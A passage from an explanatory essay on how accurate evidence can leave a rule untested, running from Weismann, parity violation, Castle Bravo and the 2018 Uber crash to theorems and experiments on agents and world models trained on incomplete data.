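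Weismann separated the *germ-plasm*, the hereditary material that passes from one generation to the next, from the body that grows around it. He denied that changes to the body affect the germ-plasm, and later biologists agreed with him. To explain how one fertilised egg gives rise to muscle, skin and nerve, he proposed that the germ-plasm breaks up as the embryo grows, so that each kind of cell ends up with only the portion it needs. The alternative is that nearly every cell keeps a full copy, and different kinds of cell use different parts of it. Stanford argues that Weismann failed to conceive of this alternative, because he thought the germ-plasm *had* to break up and could see no other way for cells to become different.

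All the ordinary facts of development fit both views. Telling them apart required a case in which a developed cell has to make something other than its own kind, and biologists already had examples. Romanes mentions that a *Begonia* leaf can grow into a whole plant. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *The Germ-Plasm*, Weismann attributed regeneration to "supplementary determinants", a reserve of hereditary units held in developed cells. With enough reserves in the right places, his theory could fit any case of regrowth, but it would lose much of what distinguished it from its rival.

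Embryologists soon produced more cases that were hard to reconcile with Weismann's theory. In the early 1890s Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea-urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete but smaller larva. In 1962 John Gurdon reported growing tadpoles from frog eggs whose nuclei he had replaced with nuclei from intestinal cells. Weismann was not entirely wrong, since the body cells of some roundworms do discard part of their chromosomes. Russell (1930), in *The Germ-Plasm Theory*, called the theory incorrect in many respects but credited its precise formulation with a lasting influence on biology.

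The question that divided Darwin from the common-cause theories needed a different test, which a rare accident in fruit flies supplied. When a white-eyed female mates with a red-eyed male, the daughters normally have red eyes and the sons white, but a few offspring show the reverse. Calvin Bridges, in work that Novick and Scholl describe, proposed that the mother's two X chromosomes had failed to separate, leaving one egg with both and another with none. Under the microscope, the exceptional daughters did have two X chromosomes and a Y. Daughters that had kept both of the mother's X chromosomes showed all of her sex-linked traits and none of the father's, while eggs that had lost the X could not pass on any of hers. If gemmules from a mother's eyes had collected in her eggs, they should have reached the eggs without an X as well, since the same mothers produced both kinds.

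Even this did not show which substance in the chromosome carried heritable traits. In 1944 Oswald Avery's group transferred a heritable trait between bacteria using extracted DNA, but critics suspected that a trace of protein was responsible. After years of purification the extract contained no more than 0.02% protein, and one critic then suggested that the DNA might just be protecting the protein that transferred the trait. Novick and Scholl admit that such experiments never rule out every alternative. But each one made the remaining alternatives more specific, and therefore easier to test.

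### Parity in the weak interactions

For most of the history of physics, no experiment had distinguished left from right. A film of any process in a mirror would show something that could also happen in the real world. Physicists call this mirror symmetry the conservation of *parity*. Forman (1982), in *Parity*, explains that physicists had good reason to like it. Physics had advanced by discarding ideas that merely reflected the human point of view, and a preference for one hand over the other looked like another such idea.

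By 1956, physicists were puzzled by two particles, the theta and the tau, that had the same mass and lifetime but decayed differently. The theta decayed into two pions (a lighter kind of particle) and the tau into three. If decays conserve parity, these could not be the same particle. Lee and Yang (1956), in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, considered whether they were the same particle and parity was not conserved. They warned that the puzzle was poor evidence for this, since physicists knew so little about such particles, but they took it as a reason to examine the evidence that parity was conserved.

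There was good evidence that parity was conserved in electromagnetism and in the strong interaction, which holds nuclei together. Rules derived from parity conservation correctly described which changes of state occur in atoms and nuclei. Protons scattered equally, to within 1%, in two mirror-image directions. The most precise test was a search for a separation of positive and negative charge inside the neutron, which parity conservation forbids and which nobody had found.

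These measurements gave little evidence about the weak interactions, which cause beta decay, the kind of radioactivity in which a nucleus emits an electron. The weak interactions are so feeble that even if they violated parity, the effect on any of these measurements would have been far too small to notice. Lee and Yang wrote that parity conservation in the weak interactions was "only an extrapolated hypothesis".

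But physicists had been studying beta decay for decades, so surely those experiments had tested it? Lee and Yang worked through them and found that they had not. Their calculation allowed for ordinary couplings, whose strengths they wrote as C, and for additional ones that violate parity, with strengths C′. In all the usual experiments, the results depended on C and C′ only through terms of the form

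|C|² + |C′|².

Suppose there is just one coupling of each kind. A world with C = 5 and C′ = 0 respects mirror symmetry, while a world with C = 3 and C′ = 4 violates it badly. In both, C² + C′² = 25, so these experiments could not distinguish the two worlds, however accurate they became. The product CC′ does differ, being 0 in the first world and 12 in the second, but it appears only in quantities that change sign in a mirror. Physicists had been measuring energies and the angles between two directions of motion, which look the same in a mirror. As with the spaced cells, the record of beta decay was extensive but included no test of the rule in question.

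The same calculation showed what to measure. A nucleus can spin, and if one lines up many nuclei so that they spin the same way, one can count the electrons that come out at each angle θ from the direction of the spin. Lee and Yang expected the distribution

I(θ) dθ = constant × (1 + α cos θ) sin θ dθ,

with α proportional to CC′. If parity holds, α is zero and equal numbers come out forwards and backwards. A split of 60% to 40% would mean that α is 0.4. They suggested cobalt-60 as the nucleus. They also explained why some experiments that looked similar would fail. Counting the gamma rays given off after the decay, for instance, would reveal nothing, because the emission of gamma rays is electromagnetic and conserves parity.

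The alternative was easy to state, and others besides Lee and Yang had stated it. *October 1956*, a historical article from the American Physical Society, records Richard Feynman raising it at a conference in April 1956. Feynman nevertheless bet against it at fifty to one. Felix Bloch offered to bet his hat, and Wolfgang Pauli wrote that he did not believe the Lord was a weak left-hander. An early search for the effect in the decay of another kind of particle was inconclusive because it had only 48 events.

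Chien-Shiung Wu, at Columbia University, had started planning the cobalt experiment before the paper appeared. Working with low-temperature physicists at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington, she used a magnetic field to align the spins of the cobalt nuclei, which she kept at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero so that heat would not knock them out of line. More electrons came out opposite to the direction of the spin than along it. A mirror would reverse the spin but not the electrons' direction, so in the mirror image more electrons would come out along the spin, which does not happen in nature.

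After hearing of Wu's result, Leon Lederman, Richard Garwin and a graduate student, Marcel Weinrich, confirmed parity violation in a single night. They used an existing muon beam, a coffee can, a wooden cutting board and some Scotch tape. Lee and Yang had also suggested a test along these lines, and neither cost nor difficulty had kept people from doing it sooner.

The historian Allan Franklin told APS that earlier experiments had revealed parity violation "but everyone missed it". The best-known were at New York University, where Richard Cox and two colleagues reported in 1928 that electrons from radium, after bouncing off two targets in turn, went more often to one side than the other. We now know that beta decay produces electrons with a preferred direction of spin, which can cause such an imbalance, but Cox's group had no theory that predicted it. Later experimenters switched to electrons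 from heated filaments, which were easier to control but have no preferred spin, so the effect disappeared and the experiments no longer tested whether parity was conserved.

Lee and Yang also examined laws other than parity. They judged that electric charge, energy, momentum and the number of heavy particles were conserved in weak interactions, but that experiments had not yet established the conservation of angular momentum, symmetry between particles and antiparticles, or symmetry under reversing time. After 1957 many physicists assumed instead that the laws of physics stay the same if one reflects the world in a mirror and also swaps particles for antiparticles. In 1964 James Cronin, Val Fitch and their colleagues found that this combined symmetry fails in a small fraction of the decays of neutral kaons, which are related to the old theta and tau.

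### The Castle Bravo test

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had allowed for lithium-6, which produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily, when a neutron strikes it. They treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as practically inert. But a sufficiently energetic neutron can also break up lithium-7, producing tritium and leaving a neutron free to cause further reactions. This takes a neutron with an energy of nearly 3 million electronvolts, and the fusion reaction releases neutrons with about 14 million. The assumption that lithium-7 was inert was therefore nearly right for slow neutrons but badly wrong for the neutrons inside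 the bomb. The 1952 test of the first full-scale American hydrogen device did not check this assumption, because that device burned liquid deuterium rather than lithium fuel.

Harold Agnew, a physicist at Los Alamos who later directed the laboratory, recalled that the people measuring the reactions had missed this one. It was an unconceived alternative that required no new physics, and measurements with fast neutrons could have added it to the table of reactions. The *vera causa* ideal would not have helped much, because everybody knew that lithium-7 existed and how it behaved under familiar conditions. The mistake was about how it would behave under other conditions.

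A second test later that month supports this explanation. It used natural lithium, which is more than 90% lithium-7, and yielded 11 megatons against an original prediction of 4. By then, Bravo's fallout had reached inhabited islands in the Marshalls and a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard. The Navy evacuated the islanders two or three days after the Bravo explosion. All of the boat's crew fell ill, and one died that September. Both the wind and the yield contributed to the exposure, and the planners had drawn their safety zone for a much smaller bomb.

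### A pedestrian outside a crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks.

The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software used an object's type to help predict its path, and it classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as stationary or travelling along the road, although she was walking steadily across it. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but it delayed braking for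 another second, as Uber had designed it to do to prevent false alarms.

Unlike the lithium reaction, this possibility was already well known. Everyone who has driven in a city knows that people cross where they like, and Uber's engineers no doubt knew it too, but their program didn't allow for it. Like the learner in the previous section whose designer left the true table out of its hypothesis class, such a system does not get better at the missing case by encountering more examples of it. Uber later changed the software to allow for people crossing anywhere and to keep an object's history when its classification changed. When run on the recorded sensor data, the new version identified a pedestrian about 4.5 seconds before impact, early enough to brake.

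This assumption does not explain the whole accident. The investigators gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and they also criticised the company's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. The operator was there to handle what the software could not, so the company was also relying on her attention, but it had no adequate way to ensure it.

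### Antihydrogen falls

Some long extrapolations turn out to be correct. According to general relativity, everything falls with the same acceleration, regardless of what it is made of. Experiments have confirmed this for ordinary materials with very high precision, but until recently nobody had observed antimatter falling. Antiparticles have the same masses as ordinary particles but opposite charges, and since the 1950s a few physicists have wondered whether gravity might pull them less strongly or even push them upwards.

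Gravity is so weak that stray electric fields easily overwhelm its effect on a charged particle. The ALPHA collaboration at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, therefore worked with antihydrogen, which is electrically neutral. In 2013 it could rule out only antihydrogen falling more than about 75 times as fast as ordinary matter, or rising more than about 65 times as fast as matter falls. It then built ALPHA-g, a tall magnetic trap. The physicists held about a hundred atoms at a time, slowly weakened the magnetic barriers at the top and bottom together, and recorded where the atoms escaped and annihilated. If antihydrogen falls like hydrogen, about 80% of the atoms should leave through the bottom.

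In 2023 the collaboration reported that antihydrogen accelerated downward at 0.75 g, where g is the acceleration of ordinary falling objects, with uncertainties of 0.13 g from the measurement and 0.16 g from the simulations. If gravity had no effect on antihydrogen, the probability of such a result would have been about 3 in 10,000. The result also ruled out upward acceleration at 1 g. The assumption held, but only to the precision of the test. The combined uncertainty is about 0.2 g, so the result is consistent with 1 g but also with 0.9 g.

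Physicists had been about as confident of this result as they had been of parity. In hindsight, I think the two cases could have been told apart beforehand, because antimatter contributes a little to ordinary matter. Protons and neutrons contain short-lived antiquarks, for example, and the amount of energy in antiparticles varies from one element to another. If antimatter fell upwards, different materials should fall at slightly different rates, and very sensitive experiments had found no such difference. That argument needs its own assumptions, but it connects the rule that had been exercised, how ordinary matter falls, to the one that hadn't, how antimatter falls. Lee and Yang had looked for a similar connection between beta-decay data and parity, and found none.

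### How often such assumptions fail

These cases show that people can have a great deal of accurate evidence and still be wrong about a rule that the evidence never exercised. They also show that the error takes several forms, and that thinking of the alternative does not prevent it if nobody tests that alternative or allows for it in the design. We cannot estimate from these cases how often the error happens, because all but one are failures, and people remember them largely for that reason.

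A small calculation shows how little that proportion means. Suppose that 1% of untested assumptions are false, and that historians write about half of the false ones but only one in a thousand of the true ones. Then failures make up

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

of the cases in the books. Now suppose instead that half of all untested assumptions are false, and that a false one is five times as likely as a true one to attract a historian. The proportion of failures in the books is again about 0.83. A reader who sees five failures for every success cannot tell a world in which untested assumptions almost never fail from one in which they fail half the time.

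Stanford chose his cases more carefully than this. Ruhmkorff notes that he picked biology because he expected unconceived alternatives to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics. But Ruhmkorff puts the effective sample size at one, because the three theories are successive attempts at the same problem. Also, historians can identify past theories that were later replaced, but nobody can show that a present theory has no serious rival left.

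Untested rules about observable events are easier to score because a test can support them, as it did for antihydrogen. But no one has the list needed to work out how often such rules hold. Someone would have to write down a field's untested assumptions before the tests and then follow up all of them, including those whose confirmation nobody finds interesting. Later measurements of physical constants can be used to check earlier error estimates, but there is no general count of how often assumptions like those in this section turned out to be right.

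Lee and Yang's paper lists four principles that experiments had not established for weak interactions: conservation of parity, conservation of angular momentum, particle–antiparticle symmetry and time-reversal symmetry. Conservation of angular momentum has held up, but the other three failed. That is a high failure rate, but theory ties the three failures closely together, and Lee and Yang drew up the list because something in that area of physics had already gone wrong.

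## Mathematical results on rules the data leave open

Lee and Yang used a formula to show why decades of beta-decay data had never tested parity. Mathematicians, economists and engineers have proved more general results about learners whose data leave some rules untested. Some results describe false beliefs that no amount of experience will correct, and others give assumptions under which a learner can predict correctly in situations it has never encountered.

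### A guarantee that covers only what the agent does

Suppose a Bayesian learner gives the true rules a prior probability w greater than zero. To predict, it averages over all the candidates, weighting each by its probability. Write μ(x) for the probability of a record x under the true rules, and ξ(x) for the probability the learner gives it. The true rules are one term in the average, so for every record, however long,

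ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x).

If the learner kept predicting worse than the true rules do, the ratio of ξ(x) to μ(x) would keep shrinking and eventually fall below w. Since that cannot happen, its errors must shrink toward zero. In a world without chance, suppose the learner always predicts the outcome it considers more probable. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, but the true rules always keep their initial probability w, so the learner makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. That limit is eight for the row of cells, where every table has a prior of 1/256, and nineteen for a larger world where the true rules have a prior of one in a million.

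The result depends on the assumption that w is not zero, which game theorists call a *grain of truth*. Under this assumption, the predictions converge even if the future does not resemble the past, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

But the guarantee covers only the record that occurs. If an agent chooses its own actions, the record contains only the outcomes of those actions. A false belief about an action the agent never takes cannot cause a prediction mistake, so the guarantee does not limit how wrong that belief can be or how long it can last. A learner that watches only spaced cells makes at most four mistakes and then predicts perfectly, whatever it believes about two live cells side by side.

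*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the same limit for AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI gives some prior probability to every environment that a computer program could produce, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. It learns to correctly predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take.

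### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter constructed a prior under which even AIXI, an agent that plans far ahead, never tries the other actions to learn what they do. Such an agent might be expected to try them eventually, because what it learns could be useful later. In a long row of cells, for example, it could find out what 110 does by risking only two live cells.

Take any computable policy π, however foolish, and any ordinary mixture ξ of all the computable environments. Now define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of zero for ever after the first departure. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell. The new prior is the mixture

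ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything that happens. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both by the same factor, and the posterior probability of ν stays at its starting value, 1/(1 + ε).

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A departure from π earns nothing if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most

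ε/(1 + ε) < ε.

The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε. With ε = 0.01, it is 99% sure that departing from π leads to hell, so it will follow π even if it expects to earn only 0.02 and another policy would in fact earn 1.

This agent has a grain of truth, since ξ′ still gives every computable environment some probability, and its on-policy predictions meet the guarantee. It never departs from its policy because its prior gives a high probability to permanent punishment, which only a departure could test. The construction is artificial, but a milder prior can have the same effect. Suppose an agent expects 0.6 from its usual policy and 0.8 from a departure that goes unpunished. It will keep to its usual policy if it thinks the chance of permanent punishment is above one in four, and nothing it sees while doing so will change that estimate.

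In passive prediction, the choice of reference computer determines which environments count as simple under the prior, but changing the computer adds only a constant number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that an agent that acts has no such guarantee, because the bias of its prior can last indefinitely.

More exploration can help the agent overcome the dogmatic prior. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike studies *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent repeatedly draws an environment at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were the true one. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, each draw has a one in eleven chance of coming from ξ rather than ν. The agent will eventually draw an environment in which departing from π earns more reward, and a single positive reward after it departs will reduce the probability of ν to zero.

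Leike proves that the value of Thompson sampling converges to that of the best policy. However, this result compares the agent only with the best policy from its current situation. An agent permanently stuck in a bad situation still meets this standard, because no policy does any better from there. Leike also assumes *recoverability*, meaning that the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes. Under this assumption, the agent's average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Leike and Hutter mention optimism and a drive to seek knowledge as other remedies. A pessimistic agent would instead accept its ignorance and keep to what it knows.

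### Players who never see the missing move

In 1993, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proposed the *self-confirming equilibrium*, which describes a similar trap in game theory. Every player does the best they can given their beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about every move players actually make, but they can be wrong about what someone would do at a point the game never reaches.

Suppose an investor can either keep her money or invest it with a partner. If she keeps it, they get 1 each. If she invests it, the partner can share the proceeds, which gives them 3 each, or take the money, which gives him 2 and her nothing. He would share, since 3 is more than 2. But she believes he would take the money, so she keeps it, and he never gets to move. They can repeat this a thousand times without anything contradicting her belief. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone responds as well as possible to what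 the others would really do. This is not one, because she would gain by investing.

With three players, false beliefs can even sustain an outcome that no shared belief could. Suppose Ann and Ben get 1 each if neither calls in Carl. If either does, Carl gives 3 to one of them and nothing to the other. Each expects him to give the 3 to the other, so neither calls him in. If they agreed on a probability p that Carl would choose Ann, then for neither to call him in, both 3p ≤ 1 and 3(1 − p) ≤ 1 would have to hold, which is impossible for any p.

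In a stricter version of the equilibrium, players must also be right about what they would see if their opponents acted strangely. This would correct Ann's belief, because if Ben once called Carl by mistake, she would see whom Carl chose. It would not correct the investor's belief, because the partner moves only if she invests. Like the agent with the dogmatic prior, she has to try the action herself to learn what follows.

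Learning does not always lead players out of such situations. Meulemans and colleagues study Bayesian agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. They prove that, given a grain of truth, these agents converge to approximate equilibria in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about the world. Those beliefs can be wrong about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

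### Inputs that reveal one combination of the parameters

Engineers face this problem when they try to learn how a machine works while a controller is running it. Suppose a tank's temperature is s degrees away from its target, the controller applies an input u, and

sₜ₊₁ = a sₜ + b uₜ.

The engineer wants to know a and b. If the controller always sets uₜ = k sₜ, then

sₜ₊₁ = (a + bk) sₜ,

and the record reveals only the combination a + bk. The table shows three of the infinitely many candidates for k = −0.5. All three fit a record in which the deviation shrinks by a fifth at every step.

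| a | b | a + bk | Deviation after ten steps with the controller off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6.2 times the original |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.11 times the original |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.001 times the original |

An engineer who believed the second row would conclude that the controller did nothing and was safe to switch off. If the first row were true, switching it off would make the temperature run away.

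The input in this example changes at every step, unlike the earlier case of a linear system whose recorded action was always zero. It still fails to separate a from b because it never varies independently of the state. Least-squares regression fails for the same reason. It has to divide by

(Σs²)(Σu²) − (Σsu)²,

which is zero when u = ks. The remedy is to add a small random signal e, so that u = ks + e. Engineers call an input *persistently exciting* if it keeps varying enough, in enough independent ways, to determine all the parameters. A weak signal is enough in principle but slow in practice. If the system is noisy, halving the size of e means that the engineer needs about four times as many observations to estimate b equally well.

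Persistent excitation makes it possible to estimate a and b, but using those estimates beyond the data relies on the assumption that the system is linear. If it is, the same estimates give the effect of an input a thousand times larger than any in the record. A heater that cuts out above a certain power isn't linear, and small test signals would never trigger the cutoff.

### Recovering a state that the learner cannot see

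The engineer could read the temperature directly. A *latent* world model has to infer the state from observations such as camera images, so it could get the state wrong as well as the dynamics. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) prove conditions under which it will get both right.

The analysis assumes that a hidden state z follows zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Baₜ + noise, where aₜ is the action, and that the observations are x = g(z), where g is unknown but loses no information. In the model, an encoder estimates the state from x, and a predictor uses that estimate and the action to predict the next estimate. All the random quantities are Gaussian. The encoder's output must have a standard Gaussian distribution, which prevents the model from making prediction trivial by mapping every observation to the same point.

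One of two further conditions concerns how predictable the state is. Let R be the covariance matrix of Az + Ba, the predictable part of the next state. The smallest eigenvalue of R must be larger than the square of its largest. Even the least predictable direction of the true state is then easier to predict than any nonlinear distortion of the state, so learning a distortion would not reduce a model's prediction error. For example, a largest eigenvalue of 0.8 and a smallest of 0.7 satisfy the condition, since 0.7 is more than 0.64, but 0.9 and 0.7 do not. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, errors changed smoothly across this boundary, so the condition, though sufficient, is probably not necessary.

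The other condition, a version of persistent excitation, requires the actions taken in any given state to vary in every direction. If both conditions hold, any model with the lowest possible prediction error recovers the true state, apart from a rotation or reflection, and correctly predicts the average effect of every action.

The theorem depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. A Gaussian policy with any random variation has some chance of producing an action close to any given action, so an unlimited supply of data covers every region of actions. The theorem therefore shows when coverage is enough, and it does not extend to rules that the data never exercise. Without any variation, the data determine only the combination A + BK, where K is the policy's fixed response to the state, as with the tank.

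Zhang and colleagues also show how weak the guarantee becomes when actions vary only slightly. If the random part of the action has standard deviation σ, there is a predictor whose mean squared error is higher than the best possible by only δ on the usual actions, but which has an error of

δ/σ²

on actions that vary with standard deviation 1. With σ = 0.1, that is a hundred times as large. A trained model need not be this bad, but low error on the usual actions does not rule it out. In their experiments, models trained without any random variation predicted the usual actions accurately and others badly. Planning errors fell sharply as the variation increased.

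In a simulator, researchers can create this kind of variation by returning to the same state and taking a different action. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did so in *OpenWAM*, a study of robot models. A model trained only on demonstrations picked the correct outcome of an action from sixteen possibilities 21.1% of the time, and adding the alternative actions to the training data raised this to 71.3%.

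A similar requirement applies when the rules differ between environments, as when gravity varies. *Meta-iLaD* (2026) gives conditions under which a learner can recover the hidden quantity that distinguishes the environments, up to its scale, its starting point and the order of its components. These conditions include sufficient variability among the observed environments. In an extreme case, a learner that has observed only one strength of gravity has no data on what changing it would do.

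### New combinations of familiar parts

A row of 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, so a learner can observe only a tiny fraction of them. But a learner who knows that the rule is local and has seen all eight patterns can predict what follows from any state.

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, state this idea for world models in general. They divide the state into K parts, such as the positions of a gripper and a block. A separate mechanism determines the next value of each part, using only a few features of the current state and action as its inputs. The mechanisms can differ between regimes, for example between free motion and contact. Their proposition makes four assumptions:

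1. The rules are the same in training and in use, and the current state contains everything relevant to the next one.
2. The learner can tell which regime applies, and it has learned each mechanism accurately on the inputs that occurred in training.
3. Each mechanism depends only on its own small set of inputs.
4. In the new situation, every mechanism receives inputs that it also received in training, within the same regime.

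If the error in mechanism k is at most εₖ on its training inputs, then the error in predicting the whole next state is at most

√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²).

With four mechanisms and an error of at most 0.01 in each, the total error is at most 0.02, even if the combination as a whole is new. The proof is short because it relies on the fourth assumption, *local coverage*, under which no mechanism ever receives an unfamiliar input.

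The bound does not apply to a mechanism that was never triggered in training. Suppose a learner has seen only spaced cells and has settled on Rule 204, as a network biased towards low-degree polynomials would, but the world follows Rule 4. The learner makes no errors on the four patterns it has seen. Given a row of 100 live cells, it predicts that all of them will survive, but they all die. The bound does not rule out this error because the patterns 111, 110 and 011 never occurred in training. Nam and colleagues likewise say that their result does not solve the problem of extrapolating to "genuinely new local interactions".

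We can also overlook an unexercised rule when we make the third assumption. Suppose doctors have tested two drugs separately and found both safe. If each drug acts through its own mechanism, those tests also cover the combination. But if one drug blocks the enzyme that breaks down the other, a mechanism takes both drugs as inputs, and no test of a single drug has triggered it. The doctors can apply the proposition only if they already have some reason to think the drugs do not interact.

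Nam and colleagues trained models on robot tasks and then tested them on tasks with new goals, which combined familiar positions and actions in unfamiliar ways. They gave some models the true state instead of images to rule out poor vision as the cause of errors. On four tasks that mainly involved free movement, one such model's short-range prediction error was between 0.05 and 14 times its error on the original task. On four tasks that depended on contact between objects, it was between 52 and 940 times as large. Some of the ratios are high partly because the original errors were tiny, but the pattern fits the idea that free movement reuses familiar mechanisms and new kinds of contact do not.

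### What success at many goals implies

One can also reason in the other direction, from an agent's success to the accuracy of its dynamics. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider a world with fixed rules and finitely many states, where the agent can observe every state and reach any state from any other. The agent accepts goals with up to n steps, and for every such goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can query the agent with different goals can work out the world's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

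A simplified method from Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, uses an agent's choices to estimate the unknown probability p that an action a in state s leads to state s′. A perfect agent has two ways to succeed and must commit to one with its first move. It can try the action once and land in s′, with probability p, or try it three times and miss s′ every time, with probability (1 − p)³. If it chooses the three misses, p is at most 0.318. If, in a second choice, it prefers one hit to four misses, p is at least 0.276. Together, these two choices place p in a range about 0.04 wide, and further choices narrow it.

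Richens and colleagues used more complicated goals, which ask the agent to land in s′ at most k times or more than k times. For an imperfect agent, the error in the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With p = 0.3, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.07. For a rare event with p = 0.001, it is about 0.005, nearly five times p, so the agent could behave as if the event never happened. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not learn every improbable transition, which matters if one of them is a disaster. They also prove that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

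Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is less than one half. Without this condition, an agent could always choose between "at most k" and "more than k" by tossing a coin. Its choices would reveal nothing, but it would still succeed at least half as often as the best agent.

The theorem also extends to agents that cannot fully observe the state, even if every state looks the same to them. This is because the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent has to choose the likelier one even if it will never find out whether it succeeded. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, even a perfect agent might not need the true dynamics.

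All these results depend on the assumption that the agent succeeds at goals that require the transition in question. An agent that reliably achieves goals involving adjacent live cells must behave as if it knew what 110 does. But a record of spaced cells cannot show that an agent would achieve those goals. To find out, someone would have to give the agent those goals and check the results, which would exercise the rule. The theorem also does not explain how an agent could become that capable without relevant experience.

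Success at a single task justifies much less. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of world model on simple control problems, such as swinging up a pole on a cart. Some of the systems earned high rewards even though their models' predictions went wrong within a few steps. One system, working from images, performed much worse on two of the three problems when the researchers removed the parts that had learned about rewards and actions and planned with its dynamics alone. These results are consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which requires success at many goals and concerns what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour as a whole, not the accuracy of the component that engineers call the model.

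No realistic agent succeeds at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if an agent's choices depend only on the current state and goal, and it is less than perfect, then for any δ below 1 there is some long enough goal at which it does worse than the standard allows. They therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible chance of success depends on that transition alone. If the agent meets the standard on those goals, with δ below one half, the error for that transition is at most

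1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

For p = 0.3, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.03, less than half the earlier bound. But their procedure can issue the certificate only if someone already knows how the transition behaves, because it requires the true value of p or a reliable estimate of it, perhaps from a simulator or past records.

Lu and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour on goals it fails to achieve is not enough to identify the dynamics. One can always construct a false set of rules under which the same behaviour would count as competent. An agent that keeps walking into a wall, for example, may believe there is a door there, or it may know about the wall and plan badly.

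They also tried the procedure in a simulated maze with 625 positions. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. With a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent moved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

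## Experiments on networks trained with part of the world missing

Coverage theorems give conditions under which data determine a rule. When the data don't determine a rule, the theorems don't predict which version a neural network will learn. Researchers can find out by removing some cases, training a network on the rest and testing it on the cases they removed.

### The fit of lowest degree

This line of work began with a 2023 conference paper, which Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) extended in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. The network has to learn a function of strings of bits, each 1 or −1. It trains on every string outside a set U until it makes no errors on them, and its score is its average error on the strings in U. A shortage of examples from outside U therefore cannot explain its mistakes.

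There is exactly one way to write any function of such bits as a sum of products of different bits, each with its own coefficient. For a majority vote among three people, with 1 for yes and −1 for no, it is

Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

The degree of a product is the number of bits in it, so x₁x₂x₃ has degree 3. Many functions may fit the training data. The *minimum-degree interpolator* is the one with the least weight on products of the highest degree, where weight means the sum of the squared coefficients. If several functions tie, choosing the least weight at each lower degree in turn always leaves exactly one.

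Now suppose that voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in the training data. At least one of x₁ and x₂ is then always 1, so (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is zero in every case the network sees, and adding any multiple of it to the majority function changes nothing there. Multiplying it by x₃/2 before adding it removes the term of degree 3:

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2 + (x₃/2)(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

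This is the minimum-degree interpolator, and it agrees with majority in all six cases that occur. But if voters 1 and 2 vote no and voter 3 votes yes, its value is (−1 − 1 + 2 + 1 + 1)/2 = 1, so the outcome is yes despite two noes. If all three vote no, its value is −3, which has the right sign. Voter 3 therefore decides the outcome whenever the other two vote no. For the spaced cells, the same principle gives Rule 204, because the outcome is then just the state of the middle cell, a single term of degree 1.

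The random features model gives the clearest explanation of why a network would fit its training data with a low-degree function. It is a simple network in which the first layer's weights are random and training changes only the last layer. With d input bits, the average squared strength of a product of k bits in a random feature is on the order of 1/dᵏ. The last layer therefore needs large weights to express a product of many bits, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights. Abbe and colleagues prove that this model approaches the minimum-degree interpolator as the network becomes wide and the strings long, if the function depends on a fixed number of bits and the network's nonlinearity meets a technical condition. They prove related results for two kinds of linear network.

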